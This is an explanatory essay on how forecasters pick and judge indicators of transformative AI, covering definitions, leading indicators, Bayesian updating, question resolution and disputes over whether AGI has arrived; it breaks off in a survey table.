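# Choosing good indicators of transformative AI

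## What an indicator of transformative AI is for

An indicator of transformative AI is an observable event or measure that people take as evidence about whether artificial intelligence is about to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Examples include scores on difficult tests, the computing power that companies put into their largest AI systems, and the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves.

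Forecasters watch indicators of transformative AI because they cannot directly measure how transformative AI is. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, describes this problem in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*. Anyone who wants to know when the world's population will reach ten billion can extrapolate from a long record of population figures, but there is no such number for the "transformativeness" of AI.

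Karnofsky doubts that anyone could plot how impressive AI systems are to see where the curve is heading. AI systems do not acquire abilities in the order people do. Programs played superhuman chess by 1997, but telling pictures of dogs from pictures of cats was still a competition problem in 2013. He also reports that researchers he knows disagree completely about the same new result, with one calling it huge and another minor.

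People also cannot count on sensing that transformative AI is close. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers built their aeroplane two years later.

Karnofsky's alternative is to find an underlying quantity that changes predictably and use it to forecast the event. A pan of water at 150°F shows no bubbles, but someone who has watched it heat up from 70°F can expect bubbles at 212°F. In January 2020, most people did not yet see COVID-19 as an emergency, but case counts were growing exponentially, and some people inferred what might follow. Forecasting AI this way is harder than forecasting when water will boil, because nobody knows what reading on any measure of AI corresponds to 212°F.

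### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI is usually defined as AI that brings about a change comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution, a definition Karnofsky gave in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). This is a very high bar, because the agricultural revolution took people from hunting and gathering into settled civilisations, and the industrial revolution began a period of economic growth that has not ended.

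Since that wording leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a change of that size.
- It could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of its wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
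- It could itself be the technology that drives the change, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

None of these requires a machine with every human ability. This is the main difference between transformative AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most cognitive work. A system that sped up science as much as the industrial revolution sped up technology would be transformative even if it did everything else badly.

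Other writers use "transformative" more loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compare four published definitions and find all of them somewhat ambiguous. They also point out that consultancies and the White House already spoke of AI "transforming" business and American life in 2018, meaning something far smaller. They therefore separate levels of change: nuclear weapons irreversibly altered one domain, warfare; electricity spread through the whole economy; and only the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed the basic conditions of human life. Dafoe aims at an intermediate level, "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", partly because the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people who saw them. Karnofsky's meaning is still the reference point, and Open Philanthropy published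 a separate note to stress that it meant an extremely large change.

The choice affects what a forecaster should watch. Someone worried about surveillance that entrenches dictatorships needs different evidence from someone waiting for world economic output to grow much faster.

### The event and the sign of it

In a short appendix on choosing what to forecast, Dafoe writes E for the occurrence, or near occurrence, of some important event, and Y for the indicator being reached. E may be transformative AI as a whole, or something smaller that matters in its own right, such as AI that threatens the jobs of a large group of people or makes cyberattacks much more potent. Y is meant to provide evidence about E before E is obvious to everyone.

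Economists have worked this way for decades. They cannot see a recession coming directly, so they watch measures that tend to change first. Permits to build new homes are a standard example in LibreTexts' *Leading Coincident and Lagging Economic Indicators*. Builders need permits before they start work, and construction usually rises or falls before most other production, so permits often fall before the wider economy does.

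Permits are therefore a leading indicator, one that moves before the target event. A coincident indicator moves at about the same time as the event, and a lagging indicator moves afterwards. *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators*, an encyclopedia entry on the American indexes, sorts them by when they turn relative to the business-cycle peaks and troughs that a committee of economists designates.

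A leading indicator's lead time is the interval between its signal and the event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes economic statistics, aims for six to nine months with its leading indicators, though the actual interval varies. These indicators show that a turn in the economy is coming, but not how large it will be. Forecasters of AI should probably expect no better.

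Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the event it is used to track. If an AI system passes a demanding test of scientific research, for example, the result comes when the ability appears or slightly after, but it may come years before medicine changes.

### Capability, deployment and societal change

That ambiguity causes much confusion, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to clear it up by separating three stages. A capability exists when an AI system first has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products or ways of working. Societal change begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become measurable on a large scale. (Language models drafted most of this RAND study's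 text, and its human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

Electricity shows how far apart the stages can be. Sarma and colleagues cite research that dates the productivity gains across American manufacturing to two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. An observer who took the first electric motors as a sign of imminent economic change would have been right that change was coming but would have expected it decades too early.

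AI may spread faster than electricity did. Companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike an electric motor, might help with its own deployment. These are good reasons not to assume that AI will follow electricity's timetable. They don't show that the gap will vanish, since reorganising a hospital around a chatbot takes much longer than signing up for one.

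Much apparent disagreement about dates comes from mixing up the stages. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast when the economy will change. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

Karnofsky's definition covers more than one stage. The short version describes a change in society, but the clause about jobs in the longer version describes a capability. AI would meet that clause as soon as systems with that capability existed, even if no employer had yet bought one.

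### Updating a forecast and deciding when to act

A forecaster uses an indicator to update her estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. When she sees a result that is more likely if transformative AI is near than if it isn't, she raises her probability that it will arrive within, say, ten years. Weak evidence is useful for this purpose because many small updates add up, and an indicator with a short lead time still improves the forecast.

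A government or an AI company may instead want to use the indicator to decide when to act. It then needs a trigger, a level at which it has said in advance that it will act or at least reassess. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing when AI completes several-week software projects on its own, or when more than half of AI research is automated.

Lead time matters much more here. A health ministry might need two years to assemble a team able to test whether AI systems can help design pathogens. An indicator that moves six months before the danger would improve everybody's forecasts but be nearly useless to the ministry. Mistakes also have consequences that they don't have in forecasting. A false alarm can lead to costly, unnecessary rules, and a missed warning can leave a dangerous capability without safeguards.

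The right stage to watch depends on the decision. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it, so security policy has to respond to capability. Policy on jobs can wait for observed effects on employment and wages, although Sarma and colleagues warn that responses such as retraining programmes and unemployment insurance take years to build and have to be ready before those effects appear.

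Even a perfect forecast would not determine what to do. Two officials who agree that an event has a 20% chance of happening can still choose differently, because they have different powers, budgets and tolerance for risk.

### How a forecasting question works

To forecast with an indicator, someone has to turn it into a question with a definite answer. Sarma and colleagues give the example "Will an AI system score above 90 percent on MMLU by 2025?" MMLU is a test of expert-level knowledge across 57 subjects.

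A judge could still have trouble resolving this question, even though it looks precise. "By 2025" might mean before the year begins or before it ends. It is also unclear whether a company's own score counts or only an outside tester's. This matters in practice because developers often use non-standard prompting, and outside evaluations often produce substantially lower scores.

The question writer therefore sets resolution criteria, the rules a judge will later use to decide whether the event has happened. These specify details such as the version of the test, the conditions, the source of the score and the deadline. Dafoe wants judges never to have to ask what the writer meant. He borrows a check from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. The writer imagines putting the question to a clairvoyant, and if the clairvoyant would need clarification before answering, the question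 needs more work.

Forecasters then give their probabilities and revise them as news comes in. Platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold collect predictions from many people and reward accuracy through scoring rules or markets. When the deadline passes, a judge applies the criteria and resolves the question. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who said 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happened and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it did not.

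The question "Will transformative AI arrive by 2040?" would fail the clairvoyant test. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, faced this problem when they surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. They defined transformative AI as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, but judged even that too ambiguous to forecast and left the term out of the questionnaire. Instead they asked when AI would be able to do given shares of the tasks that people are currently paid to do. For each share, respondents gave the number of years until they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do it, which is enough to sketch a probability curve for each person. For 90% of tasks, the median answers were 10, 25 and 50 years.

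This is clearly better than asking about a vague word, but a judge still could not resolve the question, because nobody publishes the share of human tasks that AI can do. The respondents had to guess even the figure for 2018, and their median guess was 21.5%.

Small changes of wording can also move the answers by decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to deployment, which takes time after the capability exists. Karnofsky saw a similar gap in an earlier round of the survey, but concluded that the respondents weren't thinking very hard. The wording he quotes supports his explanation, because the question was about when all occupations would be "fully automatable", which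 depends on what machines can do and not on whether employers use them.

### What people propose to watch

The best-known candidate indicators are broad goals such as AGI, which has no generally accepted definition. Expert-chosen milestones are narrower achievements that specialists pick because reaching them, or failing to, would change what they expect next. Inputs, such as computing power and investment, and capability measures, such as test scores and the length of task that an AI system can complete, can be plotted over time. Effects on research and the economy include the share of AI research that AI has taken over, as well as changes in productivity and employment.

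Choosing an indicator mainly means weighing how closely it relates to an event that matters, how much it would shift a forecast, how precisely a judge could apply it, and how easily someone could game it. Three disputes make the choice harder. The first is whether an indicator stays informative once it becomes a target, since a developer may be able to raise a test score without improving the underlying ability. The second is whether anyone can validate an indicator in advance. Economists can check building permits against many past recessions, but transformative AI has never happened. The third is whether reaching an indicator should trigger action by itself or only oblige people to stop and reassess.

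## The criteria for a good indicator, and where they conflict

The appendix to Dafoe's research agenda lists six criteria for choosing what to forecast about AI. They mostly concern relevance, precision, informativeness (how far the outcome should shift a forecast) and gaming (reaching or avoiding an indicator in a way that breaks its link with the target event).

| Dafoe's criterion | What it requires | Term |
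|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The indicator bears on an important economic, security or technical achievement | Relevance |
| Accurate | It appears when the target event is near, and only then | Informativeness (gaming is one way to lose it) |
| Well specified | Judges can agree from public evidence on whether AI has reached it | Precision |
| Somewhat probable in the near term | Nobody can be confident about the outcome in advance | Informativeness |
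| "Epistemically temporally fractal" | People who forecast it well also tend to forecast the distant future well | None: it concerns the forecasters |
| Jointly informative | Each indicator in a set adds something that the others do not | Informativeness of the whole set |

An indicator can be relevant without affecting anyone directly. Dafoe includes capabilities with obvious uses, such as lie detection, but also purely technical achievements. A technical achievement qualifies if researchers think it is a crucial step towards more powerful AI, if it is central to many different problems, or if it would speed up AI research.

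### How far a signal should move a forecast

Dafoe expresses accuracy as two conditions on the target event E and the indicator Y:

P(Y | E) ≈ 1

P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1

A good indicator is almost certain to have appeared if transformative AI is near, and almost certain not to have appeared if it isn't.

Dafoe describes two ways an indicator can fall short. Developers may be able to game it, or it may be noisy, meaning that the result depends on something irrelevant, such as whether researchers concentrate on a target because it has become a symbol. If three laboratories spend a year on a famous mathematical puzzle because solving it would make headlines, the solution partly reflects where they put their effort.

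Even an accurate indicator can leave a forecaster quite unsure, because the two conditions leave out the base rate. This is the probability of the target event before anyone looks at the indicator. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that transformative AI is near, and that both of Dafoe's conditions hold at 90%. She can work out what a signal means by imagining 1,000 situations like her own:

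- In 100 of them transformative AI is near, and the indicator appears in 90 of those.
- In the other 900 transformative AI is not near, but the indicator still appears in 90, because it gives a false alarm 10% of the time.

The indicator therefore appears in 180 situations, and transformative AI is near in only half of them. An indicator that seemed 90% reliable has raised her probability from 10% to 50%. If the indicator does not appear, transformative AI is near in 10 of the remaining 820 situations, so her probability falls to about 1.2%.

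The calculation is quicker with odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if the target event is near, divided by its probability if the event is not near. Here it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The forecaster multiplies her earlier odds by this ratio, so a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, becomes odds of 9 to 9, or 50%.

People who agree on how good an indicator is will still disagree about whether transformative AI is near if they start from different base rates. After the same signal, someone who began at 1% should move to about 8%, while someone who began at 50% should move to 90%.

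The example also shows that false alarms matter more after a signal, while missed warnings matter more after silence. Raising P(Y | E) from 90% to 99% would increase the forecaster's probability after a signal only from 50% to 52%, but raising P(not Y | not E) to 99% instead would increase it to 91%. After silence, the first change would cut her probability from 1.2% to about 0.1%, and the second would barely alter it. Someone who wants a convincing alarm for an unlikely event should therefore look for an indicator with very few false alarms, and someone who wants reassurance should look for one with very few missed warnings. Forecasters have to estimate these percentages for transformative AI.

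### Why forecasters learn most from uncertain outcomes

Dafoe also wants targets that have a real chance of coming true soon. If every target has a probability below 1%, forecasters will probably see none of them come true and learn very little. He argues that forecasters learn most when the probability is close to 50%.

Information theory puts a number on this. If an event has probability p, the average amount of information in learning whether it happened is its entropy, measured in bits:

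H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A yes-or-no indicator with a 50% chance of occurring has an entropy of 1 bit, the most information that such an indicator can provide on average. At a 1% chance, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. The event would provide 6.6 bits if it occurred, but 99 times out of 100 it does not, and its absence provides less than 0.02 bits.

However, entropy measures how much people learn about the indicator, not how much they learn about the target event they care about. For example, a coin toss provides a full bit of information but has nothing to do with AI. Dafoe's advice to aim for 50% therefore only makes sense for indicators that are already relevant and accurate.

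The table below compares three indicators for a forecaster who starts with a 10% probability that transformative AI is near. The first is the 90% accurate indicator from the earlier example. The long shot is an achievement with a 9% chance of happening if transformative AI is near and a 0.1% chance if it is not.

| Indicator | Chance that it appears | Probability of the target event if it appears | Probability if it does not | Information in the outcome | Information about the target event |
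|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate indicator | 18% | 50% | 1.2% | 0.68 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Long shot | 1% | 91% | 9.2% | 0.08 bits | 0.026 bits |
| Coin toss | 50% | 10% | 10% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The long shot would be much more dramatic news if it came true, but on average the forecaster would learn about eight times as much from the ordinary indicator.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, make a similar point about war. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the danger of nuclear extinction, but they suggest its probability is below 1 in 100,000. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea that killed a few people are much more likely, at perhaps 1% to 10%, but would barely change the long-run risk. They advise question writers to look for events between these extremes.

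Dafoe wants forecasters to keep some long shots, noting that people should learn a lot from one that comes true. A long shot can also be worth asking about when someone thinks it is much more likely than others do. If most researchers give an achievement a 1% chance and one of them gives it 40%, she will learn a good deal from either outcome, even though her colleagues expect to learn almost nothing. The right probability for a target therefore depends partly on who is forecasting.

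### Choosing indicators that work together

Several good indicators can still make a poor set if they all provide the same evidence. Suppose the forecaster who started at 10% sees two signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 9. The signals are independent if, once we know whether transformative AI is near, seeing one doesn't change the probability of seeing the other. In that case she can multiply her odds by 9 twice, which takes her from 10% to 50% and then to 90%.

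Now suppose the first signal is a score above 90% on some test and the second is a score above 80% on the same test. Any system that scores above 90% has also scored above 80%, so once she has counted the first signal, the second adds nothing and she should stay at 50%.

Most pairs of indicators fall between these cases. Two tests of programming ability will usually rise together, whether or not transformative AI is near. After a system passes one of them, a pass on the other might be only 1.5 times as likely if transformative AI is near as if it is not. The second pass would then raise the forecaster's probability that it is near from 50% to 60%. She can become overconfident if she treats related results as independent. Multiplying the ratios for three related signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, would take her from 10% to almost 99%.

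Karger and colleagues describe an attempt to avoid this. In 2015, experts nominated three early warning signs of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution", in which rapid advances in AI badly disrupt white-collar work by about 2040. They had been asked for signs that correlated strongly with this outcome but weakly with each other. Karger and colleagues expect a well-chosen cluster like this to be less noisy than any single indicator, but acknowledge that they had no objective way to check whether the experts had chosen well.

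Dafoe adds that a set of indicators should cover the different causal routes to the events that matter. This is especially important when the indicators show no change. If AI systems make no progress on a dozen programming tests, that is some reassurance about automated software development, but very little about AI-powered surveillance. But covering every route takes up forecasters' limited time. Karger and colleagues want question writers to include the main routes to a disaster without overwhelming forecasters with minor ones, which they say is tricky.

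### What the clairvoyance test checks

Dafoe's clairvoyance test checks whether a question is precise enough for someone who can see the future to answer it. "Will AI make a major scientific discovery by the end of 2028?" fails the test. A clairvoyant who can see every experiment and published paper between now and then still cannot answer, because the question doesn't specify which discoveries count as major, how much help from human scientists is allowed, or whether the deadline applies to the discovery or to its publication.

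A writer could instead ask whether *Nature* or *Science* will publish a paper by 31 December 2028 stating that an AI system proposed the paper's central hypothesis. The clairvoyant could answer this with few or no further questions.

A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still be useless to an ordinary judge. For example, a clairvoyant would know what share of a company's code AI wrote last month, but a judge knows only what the company publishes. Dafoe therefore requires targets to be publicly observable as well as unambiguous.

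There is some evidence that missing data can make even a carefully worded question impossible to resolve. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write and then resolve 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. An expert forecaster carefully checked 100 of these and found three that a judge should have declared void, all because data was unavailable. A US government shutdown stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the necessary information for the other two.

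From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulment, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. The comparison is rough, since three cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 8%. Their questions also covered less than three months. A question about transformative AI may have to stay open for ten years, which gives companies much more time to stop publishing a figure or withdraw a test.

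An indicator can be precise without being numerical. Dafoe also accepts subjective targets if different judges are likely to agree on them. For example, a panel of chemists might easily agree on whether an AI system had competently planned a difficult synthesis, even if nobody could score competence.

### Testing the forecasters

Dafoe calls forecasting targets "epistemically temporally fractal" if success at short-range forecasts shows who will succeed at long-range ones. A fractal is a shape with similar patterns at large and small scales, and the idea is that forecasting skill should look similar over one year and over ten.

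It would be very useful if people's accuracy on near-term targets indicated whose long-term forecasts deserve attention, because we can check one-year forecasts long before twenty-year ones. Dafoe thinks near-term targets are more likely to have this property when they depend on causes that will still matter in the long run. For example, the supply of advanced chips may influence AI progress both next year and in a decade, while the week a company announces a product probably matters only next year.

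Bosse and colleagues found a pattern that shows how the property can fail. Some of their questions asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months. The answer was almost always no, because such institutions move slowly. A forecaster who learned this rule would have scored well, but her score would not show that she could predict which plans would eventually succeed.

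Karger and colleagues acknowledge that we don't yet know how quickly the connection between short-range and long-range forecasting skill weakens. They still think forecasting tournaments can help with distant risks, mainly by finding people who are good at updating their beliefs over short periods and can guide a series of smaller policy decisions.

This criterion matters much more to someone deciding whose forecast to trust than to an official who watches an indicator directly. Lists of criteria also differ because they serve different purposes. Bosse and colleagues wanted questions for comparing AI forecasters, so like Dafoe they looked for clear wording, probabilities away from 0% and 100%, and outcomes that do not depend on each other. But they treated relevance to real decisions as secondary, which suits their purpose, since an AI forecaster can demonstrate its skill on questions that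 no official needs answered.

### How intelligence analysts choose warning signs

Intelligence analysts also look for signs of events that they cannot yet observe. According to *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides by Pherson Associates, a good indicator should be observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Observability and reliability correspond roughly to Dafoe's "well specified". In one example from the slides, "nervous" is not a usable description until someone has defined it in tangible terms. Validity and uniqueness correspond to his criterion of accuracy.

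Stability matters for AI indicators, although it has no direct counterpart on Dafoe's list. Analysts can compare this year's reading with last year's only if the indicator still measures the same thing. A test whose questions keep changing may be precise each year and still be useless for showing a trend.

Pherson Associates define an indicator as a set of observable facts that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the event were taking place. This is close to applying Dafoe's condition, that P(not Y | not E) should be near 1, to a whole set of facts. Pherson Associates' signs of a drug laboratory include exhaust fans that run in cold weather, covered windows and purchases of acetone in multi-gallon lots. Each sign has innocent explanations, but few innocent households would show all of them.

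The slides also describe a way to compare several possible futures. Analysts draw up a table with scenarios across the top and indicators down the side. For each pair, they judge how likely the indicator is to appear in that scenario, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". They then discard indicators that are likely in most scenarios, because seeing one would not help tell the scenarios apart.

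One of the lists in the slides shows why this is necessary. It includes a decline in gang violence as a sign that one gang has come to dominate an area, but violence would also decline if the police had broken up the gangs. Reports that shopkeepers all pay protection money to the same gang would distinguish the two explanations much better.

*Study in Indications Methodology*, published by the CIA, applied this approach on a larger scale. It considered 123 existing warning indicators alongside seven hypotheses about hostile action, which ranged from a premeditated surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Dafoe's formula has only two possibilities, E and not E, but "not E" can cover several different situations. Spending on data centres would probably rise if transformative AI were near. It would also rise if investors were caught up in a bubble, or if AI were becoming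 a profitable but ordinary technology. A forecaster who compares transformative AI only with "AI progress stops" will greatly overestimate how much she can learn from the spending.

Analysts also face opponents who learn which indicators are in use and change their behaviour. Pherson Associates recommend regular reviews partly for this reason, and partly because people who rely on an outdated list can become complacent.

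### Where the criteria conflict

An indicator that does well on one criterion often does worse on another. Karger and colleagues call one such conflict the rigor-relevance trade-off. The questions that matter most to policymakers may take decades to resolve, while questions that resolve quickly and clearly often have a doubtful connection to anything important.

In one of their illustrations, the statement "AI is strong at software engineering" becomes a score above 70% on APPS, a collection of programming problems. A judge could easily check the score, but a system could reach it without being able to work out what clients want or maintain old code, which software engineers also do. The indicator is more precise because it covers something narrower. A more extreme example of theirs is whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, which any judge could resolve but which has no bearing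 on AI.

Bosse and colleagues found this problem even in questions that had passed automated checks for quality and clarity. When expert forecasters rated 149 of these questions, they rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and set aside 25 that a judge could resolve but that were trivial or uninteresting, so it was apparently easier to make questions clear than to make them worth asking.

Karger and colleagues propose two responses, one of which is to mix questions that are easy to resolve but of uncertain relevance with questions that are clearly relevant but hard to resolve. A forecaster can then check whether the two kinds point in the same direction.

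Karger and colleagues also propose reciprocal scoring, for questions that nobody can resolve for decades. Organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. A team asked about an AI catastrophe by 2070 can find out within days how close it came to the other team's answer. In earlier experiments, according to Karger and colleagues, predictions made this way were often as accurate as ordinary forecasts. That is encouraging for short-range questions, but it cannot show that the method works over fifty years. The researchers also acknowledge that two teams can agree perfectly because they share a misconception.

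Lead time conflicts with informativeness. Early signs are usually compatible with many futures, and the evidence becomes clearer as the event approaches. Suppose one indicator appears five years before transformative AI and has a likelihood ratio of 3. It would raise a forecaster's probability from 10% to 25%. Another appears six months before and has a likelihood ratio of 81, which would raise the same 10% to 90%. The later indicator is much better evidence, but a government that needs two years to prepare can use only the earlier one.

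Military planners have faced the same problem. Copple's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* draws on the attack on Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that the traditional practice of dividing warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" gives policymakers a false sense of security. If they count on receiving an unambiguous warning, their search for certainty can have dire consequences. Unlike an army preparing a surprise attack, AI developers often advertise their progress, so early signs of transformative AI may be easier to find, though not necessarily easier to interpret. A government that waits for 90% confidence before acting may lose most of its time to prepare, so it needs some measures that are cheap enough to justify at 25%.

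Near-term probability also conflicts with relevance. Growth of 15% a year in world economic output would be extremely relevant, but hardly anyone expects it to begin next year. A small improvement on an existing test may have a 50% chance of happening next year but give forecasters almost no information about the economy.

A longer deadline makes an unlikely event more probable. An event with a 2% chance each year has about an 18% chance over ten years, but forecasters may have to wait all ten years for the answer. If the indicator is a measured quantity, the question writer can instead choose a threshold that forecasters consider about 50% likely to be reached. For example, she might ask whether AI will do more than 30% of a laboratory's research next year, rather than all of it. But the 30% threshold may have no special importance for any decision.

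A better indicator is often an intermediate step that could plausibly happen soon and would make the larger event noticeably more likely. For example, AI that can design and run a useful experiment without help might be a step towards much faster science. The forecaster then has to judge how much more likely the step makes the larger event, usually with help from experts in the field.

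## AGI as the event to watch: the objections and the defence

AGI is the AI event people most often try to forecast, but it is a poor indicator. Although it is obviously relevant, it does much worse on the other criteria, starting with precision.

Forecasters have tried several other terms, and each has its own problem:

| Term | Usual meaning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | AI that matches people across most cognitive work | There is no agreed test, and a system's particular abilities may matter more than its generality |
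| Transformative AI | AI that precipitates a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Nobody knows quite what such a change would look like, and it depends on the world as well as on the AI |
| Human-level AI | AI about as capable as a person | A question writer can make it fairly precise, but it may come after the events that matter |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | It sets such a high bar that it will probably come after those events |
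| Point of no return | The day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much | They may lose it gradually, and forecasting that day means forecasting narrower events first |

The word "precipitates" in the definition of transformative AI is ambiguous. Suppose AI from 2025 would take ten years to transform the economy if nobody improved it further, while AI from 2026 would take one year. The 2026 systems would precipitate the change because they would transform the economy first. But the 2025 systems were already capable of causing it, so a forecaster could defend either year. Someone who thinks today's AI would eventually transform society could even say that transformative AI is already here.

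### Whether AGI has already arrived

People who work on AI disagree about whether AGI exists now, which is a worse problem than disagreeing about when it will come. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had given no evidence or definitions. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a commentary by the consultancy Forrester, faults Huang for never explaining what he meant by AGI, and Marcus for arguing from a list of ten requirements instead of a definition he had helped to develop. Some of those requirements sound more like superintelligence.

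Even when researchers are given the same definition of AGI, they disagree about whether it has arrived. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the survey, 22.3% said AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

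The sample is small, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But Dafoe's criterion requires judges to agree, and these people disagreed about the same AI systems under the same wording. About one in five would already have declared the question resolved.

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives a good reason why people disagree about what counts as AGI. Even if AGI means AI that can match humans at most tasks, people can still argue about which tasks count and which humans set the standard. A system might write a better legal summary than most adults but a worse one than most lawyers.

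### Uneven abilities and bad timing

These arguments matter more because AI's abilities improve very unevenly. If they improved together, almost any reasonable definition of AGI would give a similar date. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argue that AI can be superhuman at one video game and still fail when the game's design changes slightly. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that the researchers expected language models to fail almost every time at an unfamiliar game.

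That weakness is already shrinking. In April 2026 the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its standard setup. Before the April scores came out, Huang and the physicist who coined the term AGI had both said that AGI had arrived.

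Judging only whether a system is AGI discards most of this information. One system might program as well as the best engineers but remember nothing from one week to the next, while another has an excellent memory but programs badly. A government worried about cyberattacks should be much more concerned about the first, even if neither counts as AGI.

This is also why AGI may come too late to be a useful warning of transformative AI. AI could find software vulnerabilities or automate most AI research before it could do everything else people do. Rose Hadshar, in an article written with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes Ajeya Cotra, who built an influential model of AI timelines, as noting that HLMI is a stronger condition than transformative AI, because machines that merely complement human workers could also transform society.

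Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, object from the opposite direction in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025). They argue that there is no threshold of capability at which AI will suddenly have large economic effects, because businesses first have to develop products and change how they work. The first nuclear explosion immediately demonstrated what the bomb could do, but they think an announcement of AGI would not show a company how to plan or a government which safeguards it needs.

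Both objections can be right, because they concern different target events. AGI could come too late to warn of dangerous cyberattacks but still come decades before a productivity boom. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument depends on deployment staying slow, however, and would be much weaker if capable AI could help with its own deployment, a possibility that Sarma and colleagues raise.

### Attempts to make AGI precise

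One way to improve the definition is to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale, as Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind did in *Levels of AGI* (2023). An "emerging" system performs about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and a "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rated narrow systems separately from general ones and placed ChatGPT at the emerging level of general AI.

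The scale lets people describe progress without arguing over a single threshold. But a judge still has to decide which tasks to test, which was the hard part of the original definition.

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the overall score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, according to AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. GPT-5 gained mainly because it could handle images and audio, take in much more text at once and do better mathematics. The largest remaining gaps were in visual processing and continual learning (picking up new knowledge and skills after training).

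This improves precision, because two people who run the same tests should get similar scores. But the total is hard to interpret. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on the tenth would score 90%, and so would one that scored 90% on every ability. If the first system's missing ability was learning from experience, it might be far less useful as an employee than the second. The abilities are also weighted equally, though nobody has shown that hearing matters as much as reasoning to the events that forecasters care about. The ten separate scores are probably more useful than their sum.

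OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of AGI because they had made it part of their contract. Under their original partnership, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. As a result, much less money depended on whether AGI was declared.

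A panel can resolve a contractual question without defining AGI in general. Its ruling would be less useful to a forecaster, who would have to predict how the panel members would interpret the term and when OpenAI would declare AGI. A company with money at stake might declare AGI early or late for reasons that have little to do with its technology.

### How much the wording changes a forecast

AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published a new round in September 2026, although the researchers answered it in December 2024. Their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098.

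With the earlier figures from Portfolio and Sarma and colleagues, the results look like this:

| Year of survey | Median for every task (HLMI) | Median for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
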